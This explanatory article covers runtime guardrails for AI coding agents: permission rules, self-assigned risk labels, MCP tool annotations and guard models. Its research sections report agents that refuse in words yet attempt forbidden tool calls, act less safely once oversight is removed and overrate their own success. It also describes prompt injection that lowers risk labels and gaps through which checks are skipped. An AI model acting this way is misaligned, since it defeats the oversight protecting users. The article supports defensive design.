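# Runtime guardrails for AI agents: classifying actions before execution and enforcing the result

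## What a runtime guardrail checks and when

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It requests an action from the software around it, reads the result and requests the next action. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do much of their work through shell commands, which are typed instructions for tasks such as copying files, deleting them and running programs. A runtime guardrail checks these actions while the agent works, before each one runs. A good guardrail blocks harmful actions, such as wiping a disk or sending a password to a stranger, and lets other actions run.

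Training changes what a model tends to attempt, while a runtime guardrail checks each attempted action using the evidence available before it runs. Some guardrails use a description of the action, often written by the agent. Others examine the exact command. Neither kind can fully determine what the command will do when it runs, and this causes most of the hard cases.

### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It receives the model's requests, applies permissions and runs whatever it permits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The harness runs the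 call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of calls.

In Bolin's example, the call names the tool `shell` and includes the command `cat README.md`, the folder to run it in, and an identifier that labels the output when it comes back to the model. The model only emits text, and no file changes until the harness acts on that text.

Checks can happen at several points around that moment. The earliest is while the model is still writing the call. OpenHands, an open-source framework for building agents, lets the model attach a risk level to each action at this stage. The next is in the harness, once the arguments are complete. Claude Code then fires a PreToolUse event and passes the tool's name and arguments to any hook, a program or other handler that the user has registered for the event. A later event, PermissionRequest, fires when the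 harness is about to ask the user for approval. While the command runs, the operating system can confine it to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. After the command succeeds, a PostToolUse event delivers the arguments and the result, according to Anthropic's documentation. A check at that point can warn the agent or raise an alarm, but it is too late to stop the command from deleting files.

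### Purpose, command and effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent issues this command, describes it as "remove old build output" and labels it low risk:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

Here `rm` deletes, `-r` includes folders and their contents, and `-f` skips confirmation prompts. `$BUILD_DIR` stands for the value of the variable `BUILD_DIR`, and `/*` matches everything directly under that location except names that begin with a dot.

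A guardrail could estimate risk from the action's stated purpose, classify the exact command, or try to predict the command's effect given the machine's current state. If the command contains a shell variable, its effect depends on a value that appears in neither the stated purpose nor the command, because the shell substitutes the variable's contents only when the command runs.

| BUILD_DIR holds | What the shell passes to `rm` | Effect |
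|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/app/build` | the contents of the build folder | Compiled files disappear, and the next build recreates them |
| `/home/ana/app` | the contents of the whole project | Source code disappears, along with any work that has no copy elsewhere |
| nothing | `/etc`, `/home`, `/usr` and every other top-level directory | The machine loses every file that the agent's account has the right to delete |

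The label and the command are identical in all three rows. The agent need not be deceptive, since it may sincerely describe the action as "remove old build output" each time.

A check that receives only the command text must return the same verdict for every row. If it allows the command, it lets through the disaster in the last row, and if it blocks the command, it stops the first row, which is what the user asked for. A better classifier does not help, because the deciding fact is not in its input. The check needs more information, or the command has to be changed so that its text determines more of what it will do.

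Claude Code does some of both. Its auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in current versions, uses a second model to review most shell commands in place of the user. Anthropic calls this model the classifier. By default, it blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` when the conversation it receives contains no assignment for the variable. The classifier lifts the block if the user names the exact path or the agent reissues the command with the literal path.

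Claude Code treats the version ending in `/*` more strictly, as a possible removal of a "critical path", a group that includes the filesystem root and the user's home directory. No allow rule can approve it. The treatment is stricter because, when the variable is empty, `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` deletes nothing, but the version with `/*` targets the root.

Anthropic's suggested rewrite is `rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, where `:?` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty. This makes the command in the table's last row harmless whatever the state of the machine, and a check can confirm that from the command's text alone. The rewrite doesn't help with the middle row, where the variable holds a real but wrong path. Here Claude Code gathers a little evidence about the machine, but only about uncommitted work in one repository. Before a command that would discard such work,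 it runs `git status`, which lists files with changes not yet saved to version control, and tells the classifier whether there is any.

### Advisory and enforced verdicts

If a check flags the command, the surrounding software determines what happens next. An advisory verdict goes to the agent, a person or a log, and the command can still run. The harness or the operating system applies an enforced verdict whatever the agent does.

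OpenHands separates classification from enforcement. Its security analyzer labels an action LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or UNKNOWN, and a separate confirmation policy decides whether to pause for the user. Installing an analyzer does not change the policy. Under the NeverConfirm policy, a HIGH label on the BUILD_DIR command has no effect. Under ConfirmRisky, with its default settings, HIGH and UNKNOWN actions wait for approval while LOW and MEDIUM ones run. The agent's own LOW label would therefore let the deletion run without approval even when enforcement works correctly, because the policy acts on the label without checking its accuracy.

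Instructions to the model are advisory in the same sense. If a user writes "never delete anything outside the build folder" in the prompt, the model will probably comply. But according to Anthropic, such instructions affect what Claude tries to do and don't change what Claude Code allows. Permission rules do change what Claude Code allows, because the harness applies them.

The enforced verdict is usually allow, which lets the call run; deny, which stops it; or ask, which hands the decision to someone else. When several rules match one call, the harness needs an order of precedence, which varies by product. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Anthropic notes that a more specific rule does not change this order. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask. A call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore prompts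 the user in Claude Code but runs without a prompt under Docker.

In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build on Claude Code, a call passes through hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules and finally a function that the developer supplies. A hook can deny the call outright, but if it returns "allow", the SDK still applies the deny and ask rules. If a hook returns nothing, the call moves to the next step without being approved.

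Asking the user works only if someone is there to answer and reads the question. People who face many prompts start to approve them by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. In unattended runs there may be nobody to answer, and Claude Code has a mode that denies any action that would otherwise prompt the user. In its internal deployment of Codex, OpenAI sends requests that would cross the sandbox boundary to a reviewing model, which can approve them without interrupting the user (OpenAI, 2026).

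After a denial, the harness returns the refusal to the model, usually with a reason, and the loop continues. If the guardrail blocks the BUILD_DIR command, the agent might look up the variable and submit the literal path, which is what the designers want. It might also attempt the same deletion with a different command, which the guardrail then has to recognise.

### Counting errors

Two rates describe how often a guardrail is wrong. Take 1,000 tool calls, 50 of them dangerous, with counts invented for the arithmetic:

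| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless calls | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the guardrail lets through, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall, the share it catches, is one minus that rate, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, here 19 of 950, or 2%.

Even with a low false-positive rate, most blocks can be mistakes if dangerous calls are rare. In the table, 40 of 59 blocks are correct, about two thirds. But ordinary work probably contains far fewer dangerous calls than the table's one in twenty. If only 5 of the 1,000 calls were dangerous, and the catch rate and false-positive rate stayed the same, the guardrail would catch 4 of them and block about 20 harmless calls, so only one block in six would be correct.

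Wrongful blocks also add up over a long session, even at a low error rate. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls, an agent that makes 200 such calls will have four blocked on average, and the chance of at least one block is 98% if the errors are independent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode pauses and goes back to prompting the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. At a 2% rate, wrongful blocks alone would reach 20 after about 1,000 reviews of harmless calls.

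Both rates depend on the evaluator's choices. An ask verdict is neither a block nor a pass until someone answers it, and counting it as one or the other can change the rates considerably. The evaluator also has to decide whether "dangerous" describes a command's text alone or the command under the conditions in which it runs. Allowing the BUILD_DIR command is correct when the variable holds the build folder and a false negative when the variable is empty. A test set that labels commands by their text alone cannot record that difference.

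### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers worked on enforcement long before language models existed. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might be hostile and able to write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized references. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and privileges such as read or write in the cells.

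Anderson set three requirements for the validation mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. The study described how the Honeywell 635 failed to meet them. The machine had a hardware register that confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but its operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran in a state that suspended this check, even when working on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the checker did not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

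In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They warned that if a system saves time by storing the result of an earlier check, it must update that result when the authority changes. This warning applies to Codex's option to approve a type of action for the rest of a session.

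Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for fail-safe defaults: list what is permitted and refuse the rest. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which the user soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, perhaps unnoticed. Claude Code's critical-path check is a list of prohibitions. Anthropic says that the check can miss some commands and that a missed command gets no special handling, so an ordinary allow rule can approve it.

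Agent harnesses meet these requirements unevenly. Claude Code has some protection against tampering. Allow rules in settings files do not pre-approve writes to the folders that hold the harness's configuration, because an agent that could rewrite its own permission file could grant itself anything. A language model used as the checker cannot meet the requirement for complete testing. Some harnesses also fall short of complete mediation. In OpenHands, a developer's direct call to `execute_tool()` skips both the analyzer and the confirmation policy. The Codex sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers must provide their own guardrails.

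A deeper mismatch is that Anderson's reference monitor validates each access to a file, while a harness validates each tool call. One tool call can start a program that opens thousands of files. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that denies edits under `/secrets`. Claude Code applies the rule to its file tools and to shell commands that visibly write there, but a script that the agent runs can still write to those files directly.

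When the BUILD_DIR command runs with an empty variable, the operating system receives requests to delete specific files under `/etc` and `/usr`, with the variable already resolved. A sandbox that permits writes only in the project folder blocks these requests. It does not help if BUILD_DIR is set to the project folder itself, because sandboxed commands can still delete the working directory, as Anthropic points out.

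## Risk labels supplied by the agent or the tool

The easiest way to get a risk estimate is to ask the model that is already writing the command, as OpenHands does in its standard analyzer. A tool's author can also publish a description of the tool's behaviour along with the tool. Both methods give the harness an estimate before the command runs, with almost no extra work, but both rely on unverified claims from the model or the tool's author.

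### The OpenHands risk field

A model learns which tools it can call from a schema, a machine-readable list of the tools and their arguments. When a developer installs OpenHands' LLMSecurityAnalyzer, the harness adds a required argument named `security_risk` to the schema. OpenHands' *Security* gives the steps that follow:

1. The model writes a tool call and fills in `security_risk` along with the tool's ordinary arguments. In the project's example, the command is `rm -rf /tmp/cache` and the label is HIGH.
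2. The harness takes the label out of the arguments and stores it with its record of the action.
3. The analyzer looks up the stored label and returns it.
4. The confirmation policy compares the label with a threshold, then either lets the action run or pauses for the user.

According to OpenHands' API reference, the analyzer returns the label that the agent's model set, or UNKNOWN if it set none. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also describes the label as a self-rating, which the model supplies because its system prompt instructs it to. OpenHands' guide for developers, *Security & Action Confirmation*, contradicts the API reference at one point by mentioning "a separate LLM", and the analyzer's name also suggests that a second model examines the action.

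OpenHands defines the four levels by example. The last column gives the outcome under ConfirmRisky with its default settings.

| Label | Typical actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Reading files, listing folders, searching | Runs |
| MEDIUM | Editing or creating files, calling an API | Runs |
| HIGH | Deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Waits for the user |
| UNKNOWN | Anything not analysed or too ambiguous to rate | Waits for the user |

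The threshold is HIGH by default, and an action waits for approval if its label is at or above the threshold. Under these definitions, an agent could correctly label an API call MEDIUM even if it sends private data to a stranger, and the call would run without a prompt. To prevent this, developers can lower the threshold, which also triggers a prompt for every file edit, or rewrite the guidance the model receives. The project's sample of custom guidance tells the model to rate any transmission of data to the outside as HIGH.

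UNKNOWN has no place in the ordering. Comparing it with another level raises an error, so the policy handles it first, under a separate setting, `confirm_unknown`. This setting is on by default, so the user gets a prompt if the model leaves out the label. If it is off and the threshold is LOW, every action with a known risk level, even LOW, waits for approval, but an action labelled UNKNOWN runs without it.

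### What the label buys, and what it leaves unchecked

Self-labelling needs no extra model call. A separate reviewer would add delay and cost to each tool call it examined, and one turn can include hundreds of them.

The label also draws on everything the agent has read, including the user's request, the project's files and the output of earlier commands. For example, if the agent set `BUILD_DIR` two calls before running `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, it has the value in its context and can rate the deletion accordingly. A rule that matches only the command's text can't take that value into account. In OpenHands' example, the model also writes the command before the label, so the full command is in its context when it picks a rating.

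But none of these four steps checks the label against the command or the machine, so even a perfectly enforced policy will act on a wrong label. The label would often be wrong simply because the agent didn't know something. If a script has left BUILD_DIR empty and the agent hasn't checked, its honest label will describe the deletion it expects rather than what the command will actually do.

Any text the model reads can also influence the label. OpenHands demonstrates its confirmation prompt by asking the agent to print "hello world" and mark this harmless action as high risk, which works only if the model follows the instruction. In an attack known as prompt injection, text planted in a web page or file could instead tell the model to lower the label on a dangerous command, and the model might follow that instruction too. OpenHands acknowledges in its guide that the model "can be manipulated"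 and offers pattern-based analyzers to run alongside the self-rating.

A wrong LOW label can do a lot of damage in a default installation. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the current version of OpenHands runs the agent directly on the user's machine unless the developer opts in to a sandbox. The earlier version put every tool call in a sandbox, but this caused crashes and duplicated code, and made local work awkward.

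Even when the agent labels an action HIGH, its own description of the action influences the user's decision. In OpenHands' sample code, the approval prompt shows the model's one-line summary, followed by only the first 100 characters of the action itself. A user who approves a longer command from this prompt is relying on the agent's summary for the rest.

### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

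The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools that outside servers provide. A server publishes a definition of each tool, and since March 2025 the definition can include annotations about the tool's behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed them in a blog post a year after their introduction. Apart from a display name, there are four, all of them yes-or-no hints:

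| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
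| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | true | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

A client that honours the defaults assumes that a tool without annotations can modify and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to the post, many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults.

A tool's annotations are the same for every call. A shell tool accepts any command, but its `destructiveHint` has one value whether the agent is listing a folder or wiping a disk. An honest author has to leave it at `true`. A client that asks for confirmation before every destructive tool will then ask before every `ls`, which leads to approval fatigue. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, where the hint can't distinguish safe commands from destructive ones. The hints work better for narrow tools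 such as `delete_file`, where one value fits every call.

Even for narrow tools, the risk can depend on what else the agent has access to. MCP's maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, which is harmless enough by itself but becomes dangerous if the agent also reads text from strangers and can send messages. A planted instruction could then make the agent find private mail and forward it. No annotation on the search tool can express this risk. A working group is considering whether some annotations should be evaluated at runtime instead of being fixed in advance.

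In the current specification, dated July 28, 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted" unless they come from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations since the previous version of November 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the protocol's C# library, states that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

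This rule came out of an argument among the protocol's developers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They didn't define what makes a server trusted, and most clients trust any server the user has installed. This is a weak test, because an installed server can still label a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files.

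Falsely marking a tool as read-only is more dangerous than falsely marking it as destructive. The first error can make a trusting client skip a prompt that might have prevented damage, while the second only shows the user some needless prompts. A client can therefore accept a warning from any server, but should rely on a hint that a tool is safe only if it has reason to trust the server. When a guarantee is needed, such as that a tool can't send data out, MCP's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox.

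### When a model's words and actions disagree

An agent's self-rating raises a similar question of trust. An agent about to do something dangerous may have recognised the danger and be going ahead anyway, in which case an honest HIGH label would let the confirmation policy stop it. Or it may have missed the danger, in which case it will label the action LOW and the policy will allow it. Recent experiments have found many cases of both.

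*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often a model refuses a request in its text but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The study tested six models in February 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model had mock tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios that pressed for restricted data, most of them with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), and two legitimate requests as controls. The researchers varied the system prompt, the wording of the request and the enforcement of rules on tool calls, and ran each combination three times, for 17,420 usable results.

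Fixed rules in code determined whether a call was forbidden, and pattern matching determined whether the final text was a refusal. A run counted as a "GAP" case if the model attempted at least one forbidden call but its final text was a refusal and didn't reveal the planted personal data.

One version of the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain a refusal instead of proceeding. Even with this prompt, all six models produced GAP cases, 219 in total, or about 5% of roughly 4,500 runs. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but still attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The rate was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models.

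Some of these cases are milder than they sound. The scoring used the text written after all the tool calls had finished, so a model might have fetched the restricted records, realised what they were and then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the query was already the violation. The mock tools also returned data without checking access, so the results show what models attempt, not what a real system would have let them do.

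In one of the recorded runs, Claude recognised a jailbreak in its prompt and resolved not to help bypass security, but then tried to read four production credentials. It reasoned that it should "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The test's enforcement layer blocked the reads. But if the access control had been a policy that acts on the agent's own risk label, the decision Claude tried to leave to it would have depended on Claude's label.

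Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter. For each scenario, they asked the model to judge an action as ALLOW or BLOCK and, in a separate prompt, to choose its next tool call from a list. In 60 test scenarios, the action was feasible but broke a stated policy. Qwen3-32B judged the action as BLOCK but still gave the forbidden call a higher probability than the alternatives combined in 16 of the 60 scenarios. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60. The models did not execute any of the calls.

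The researchers found that the knowledge was still present when the model chose an action. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state during judgement could also separate permitted from prohibited actions, well above chance, from its state during action selection. But this knowledge had little influence on the choice. When the researchers altered the internal state in a direction that pushed the judgement firmly towards BLOCK, the preference for the action barely changed. At their standard strength, these alterations had between 1% and 4% of the effect of alterations aimed at the action itself.

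This result partly supports self-rating. Gemma's judgement was right and its preference wrong in all 60 cases, so external software that enforced the judgement would have stopped the wrong choice every time. But Chen and colleagues asked for the judgement separately, while an OpenHands agent writes its label inside the call it has decided to make. It is an open question whether that label would resemble the model's separate judgement or its choice of action.

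They also found that an explicit BLOCK cue in the prompt did shift the models' preferences strongly. This suggests that the label's position might matter. If the model writes the command first, as in OpenHands' example, the label comes too late to influence the command. Writing the label first might restrain the model, but the model would then be rating a command it had not yet written.

Self-ratings fail in a more worrying way when the agent doesn't notice the danger at all. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents answered general questions about risks almost perfectly, but they did worse at identifying the same risks in concrete situations, and worse still at acting safely.

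*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. The researchers varied the circumstances of 157 recorded agent runs to produce 1,249 test items, cut each one off at a critical moment and asked 20 models for the next thought and action. Three of the 20 models also served as judges, rating how clearly each thought recognised the risk and whether the action was safe. Replacing any judge that shared a developer with the model under test changed the share of actions rated safe by at most two percentage points. When carrying out the request would itself cause harm, the leading models acted unsafely 27–40% of the time. In the most common kind of unsafe response, the model's thought showed no awareness of the risk and the model simply carried out the action. An agent that doesn't recognise a risk would presumably label its action LOW.

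Models that spelled out the risk usually acted more safely, although Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time after describing a specific possible harm. The ratings of risk awareness are rough, since a panel of five judging models agreed with human raters on 68% of them in a validation exercise.

Shang and colleagues also tested models when nobody could review an action before it took effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 45 became unsafe once the researchers removed this oversight. In one scenario, models that had first held back from sharing customers' personal data went ahead after the user approved the sharing in advance and became unavailable. The study measured actions rather than risk labels, but the results are worrying for unattended runs, where the model's own risk rating may be the only check before a command executes.

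### How accurate self-assigned labels are

None of these experiments measured the false negative rate, which is what an OpenHands user most needs to know. Under the default policy, a false negative is a dangerous action that the agent labels LOW or MEDIUM. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of this rate for OpenHands or any similar scheme. There also seems to be no measurement of calibration, meaning how often actions with each label cause harm.

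The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which had agents estimate the probability that a task had succeeded. In the worst case, Gemini, estimating after the work was done, predicted a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Asking the agent to look for bugs tended to give the most accurate estimates, but did not remove the overconfidence. Agents may be just as optimistic about danger and label too many actions LOW, but this is a guess, because judging whether code works and judging whether a command is dangerous may be quite different skills.

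The missing study of label accuracy would not be hard to run, because OpenHands already stores the label with each action. Researchers could let agents work on disposable machines, record what each command changed, and compare the damage with the label. They would need to vary the state of the machine as well as the command, or they would miss cases like the empty BUILD_DIR. They would also need to include runs with planted instructions, because labels that are reliable in ordinary work may be wrong during an attack.

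### Does the agent know its own action best?

The argument for trusting the agent's label is that only the agent has the context that explains its actions. If a user asks it to delete an old test database, a rule that looks for destructive commands can detect the deletion but not that the user requested it. On this view, any outside check has less information and will make more mistakes, particularly by blocking actions the user asked for.

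The agent does have some advantage in judging risk, but much of it comes from the conversation, not from private knowledge of intent. A separate reviewer can also read the message in which the user asks for the database to be deleted, though this requires another model call. Some reviewers receive the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade them to approve it.

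The agent's intention is also a weaker guide to risk than the argument assumes. In the BUILD_DIR example, the intention is the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous. If the agent has misread the task, picked the wrong folder or accepted an attacker's instruction, the same error is likely to affect both the command and the label. An agent that meant harm would know its intention but have a strong reason to label the command LOW.

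The agent's label is still useful as a warning. As with a tool's annotations, a mistaken LOW can lead to the loss of the user's files, whereas a needless HIGH only adds a prompt. A cautious harness would let the label add a prompt but never remove one that another check requires. A LOW label then can't spare the user a prompt, so the harness needs some other way to decide which ordinary commands can run without approval.

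## Guard models that predict whether the next step will cause harm

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's own risk label can use a second model, called a guard model. It reads the run so far and the agent's proposed action, and estimates whether that action would cause harm. Researchers published several guard models in 2026, some fast enough to check every tool call.

Guard models are tested offline and live. In an offline test, the guard classifies actions from recorded runs, and researchers compare its verdicts with labels. In a live test, the guard checks a working agent's tool calls before they run, and the agent can react to a block by trying something else. A guard that does well in offline tests can still make little difference in live ones.

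### Judging an unfinished run

Before each tool call, a guard model typically receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the history of actions and results, and the candidate action:

`verdict = G(request, tools, history, candidate action)`

A guard model can output more than a safe or unsafe label for an action. The model in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also detects whether the context contains a source of risk, classifies the type of source and can locate the unsafe step.

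The guard doesn't receive the result of the candidate action, which makes its job harder than reviewing a finished run. In a finished run, a tool's output may show that a file is gone or that a password reached a stranger, but the guard has to infer such outcomes before the action runs. The step-level guard in *AgentDoG2* (2026) has the same restriction.

Skill at reviewing finished runs doesn't necessarily carry over to judging actions before they execute. Zheng and colleagues tested an earlier AgentDoG model offline, using F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On finished runs, it scored 77.8, against 63.3 for the general-purpose model it was built from. On single candidate actions, it scored 61.1, below the general-purpose model's 69.2.

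*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a guard stops attacks when it can read only part of a run. The guard, VANGUARD, writes a short forecast of what the agent will do next, then uses it to judge the run. In live tests on three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on average when the guard could read only the first quarter of a run. The rate fell to 17.5% with half the run, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with no such limit. Replacing the forecast with a summary of what actually happened next lowered the rate only to 5.2%, so some attacks succeeded even when the guard had accurate information about what came next.

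### How DreamGuard scores a step

Having a language model read a long history before every call is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) avoids this by compressing the history into a latent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that a small neural network updates at each step. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on average.

A frozen language model first converts the task instruction `e`, the latest observation and the proposed action `a` into lists of numbers. The latent state has two parts: `h`, which summarises the history, and `z`, which the network infers from `h` and the latest observation. DreamGuard then works as follows:

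1. It updates the history as if the action had run: `h' = f(h, z, a)`.
2. It predicts the other half of the next state, `z'`, from `h'` alone, because the real next observation doesn't exist yet.
3. It computes an immediate-hazard score, `hazard = σ(g₁(h', z', a, e))`, where `σ` squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1.
4. It computes an accumulated-risk score in the same way with a second predictor: `buildup = σ(g₂(h', z', a, e))`.

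Lin and colleagues trained the network first to predict a numerical representation of the next observation, and then to predict risk labels. The target for `hazard` is 1 at a hazardous step and 0 elsewhere. The target for `buildup` rises from 0.26 three steps before the hazardous step to 0.51 two steps before and 1 on the step just before, and stays at 1 for the hazardous step itself. This trains the model to flag actions that are harmless in themselves but tend to precede harm.

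Single `buildup` scores are noisy, so DreamGuard keeps two averages of them. One is a running average, `avg = β·(previous avg) + (1 − β)·buildup`, and the other, `recent`, is the plain mean of the last few scores. A "noisy-or" rule combines them with the hazard score, using weights `w` and capping each weighted term at 1. In its usual form, this is:

`S = 1 − (1 − w₁·hazard)(1 − w₂·avg)(1 − w₃·recent)`

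Several weak signals can add up under this rule. With all weights at 1, a hazard score of 0.2 and two averages of 0.3 give `S` = 0.61. The decision then depends on two thresholds:

- BLOCK if `hazard` reaches the block threshold.
- HOLD if it doesn't, but `S` reaches the hold threshold.
- PASS otherwise.

BLOCK prevents the action. HOLD also interrupts the run, but it is for accumulated or uncertain risk and allows a milder response, such as asking someone.

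### Calibrating the thresholds

Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by split-conformal calibration, a statistical method for controlling false alarms. They took `n` safe runs held out of training, recorded the highest `S` in each and sorted these maxima in ascending order. The hold threshold is the `k`-th value, where `k` is `(n + 1)(1 − α)` rounded up, or `n` if that is smaller, and `α` is the tolerated share of false alarms. With 19 safe runs and `α` = 0.1, the threshold would be the 18th value. They set the block threshold in the same way from the hazard scores, with a stricter `α`.

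Using each run's maximum controls false alarms per run instead of per step, which suits long tasks, where even rare errors add up. But the method sets no limit on missed hazards, and its promise about false alarms holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs. DreamGuard's offline results show what happens when they don't. The researchers trained and calibrated it on one dataset, SafetyDrift, and kept the same thresholds for three others:

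| Offline test set | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench (direct and indirect attacks) | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security (leaks, credential abuse and other threats) | 77.2% | 9.8% |

In the live test, GPT-5.1 worked through 100 cases from ASSE-Security with mock tools. Of 48 unsafe cases, 35 ended safely with DreamGuard, compared with 9 without a guard and 32 with TS-Guard, the next-best guard. Of 52 benign tasks, the agent completed 47 with DreamGuard and 49 without a guard. The results are good, but DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard is only three cases. The researchers set `α` to 0.6 for this test, which allows alarms on up to 60% of safe calibration runs. A company that wanted a known false-alarm rate would have to recalibrate on its own agents' runs.

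### What DreamGuard learned from

The figures in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) look best, but they are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one miss and one false alarm. Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. They tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful type of tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. They counted a run as a violation if the agent took an irreversible action over the network after reading sensitive data.

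Violations depended heavily on the type of task. They occurred in all 100 research and communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in 6 of 157 system administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every research and communication run and every data-handling run, without looking at any actions, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, which estimates the chance of a violation from the current risk level and the type of task, caught 95% with 12% false alarms on its test runs. DreamGuard reads the task instruction, so part of its SafetyDrift score may come from recognising the type of task.

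The labels are also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that their classifier can detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed that data from the text. This seems to affect Lin and colleagues' example of accumulating risk, in which an agent has to update a vulnerable Python package. The agent reads some project files, searches the code and runs `pip index versions requests`, which looks up the available versions online. It then sends a plain web request to pypi.org, the public package index. DreamGuard holds this last step with a score of 0.92, and the dataset labels it hazardous.

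The request looks like an ordinary version lookup. The `pip` command contacts the same index by default but scored 0.007, probably because the agent ran it through a code tool rather than a network tool. The example also doesn't show risk building up, since the score peaked at 0.34 on the second step and was close to zero just before the alarm.

DreamGuard raised an alarm before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. The best competing methods reached 87.1%, but their percentages are consistent with a set of 31 runs and DreamGuard's with 27, so the comparison may not be like for like. Offline scoring counts every early alarm in an unsafe run as a success. In deployment, an early alarm would interrupt an action that was still harmless, and nobody could tell whether the agent would have gone on to cause harm.

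### How StepGuard gets its labels

StepGuard is a language model with 4 billion parameters that writes a short analysis before its verdict. To train it, Zheng and colleagues needed many examples of single actions with reliable labels, but real unsafe runs are rare and labelling by hand is slow. They built StepGen, a pipeline in which another language model plays both the agent and its tools:

1. StepGen picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools, and plans a task in which one particular step is the first unsafe one.
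2. It plays out the run with simulated tool results.
3. It goes back to the moment before the unsafe step and writes two other continuations. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it recognises the risk and continues safely.
4. It writes a separate, harmless run that uses the same tools.

The first three runs share a history and differ only in what the agent does next, so the guard can't get them all right by reacting to a suspicious context. The guard learns from the harmless run that a payment tool or a shell isn't dangerous in itself. Automatic checks then discard most of the output. In one batch, they kept 1,630 of 5,250 groups. Zheng and colleagues trained on 7,000 examples, half of them safe. They didn't audit these labels by hand, but they did check 100 recorded runs from an outside dataset, on which StepGuard was 82% accurate.

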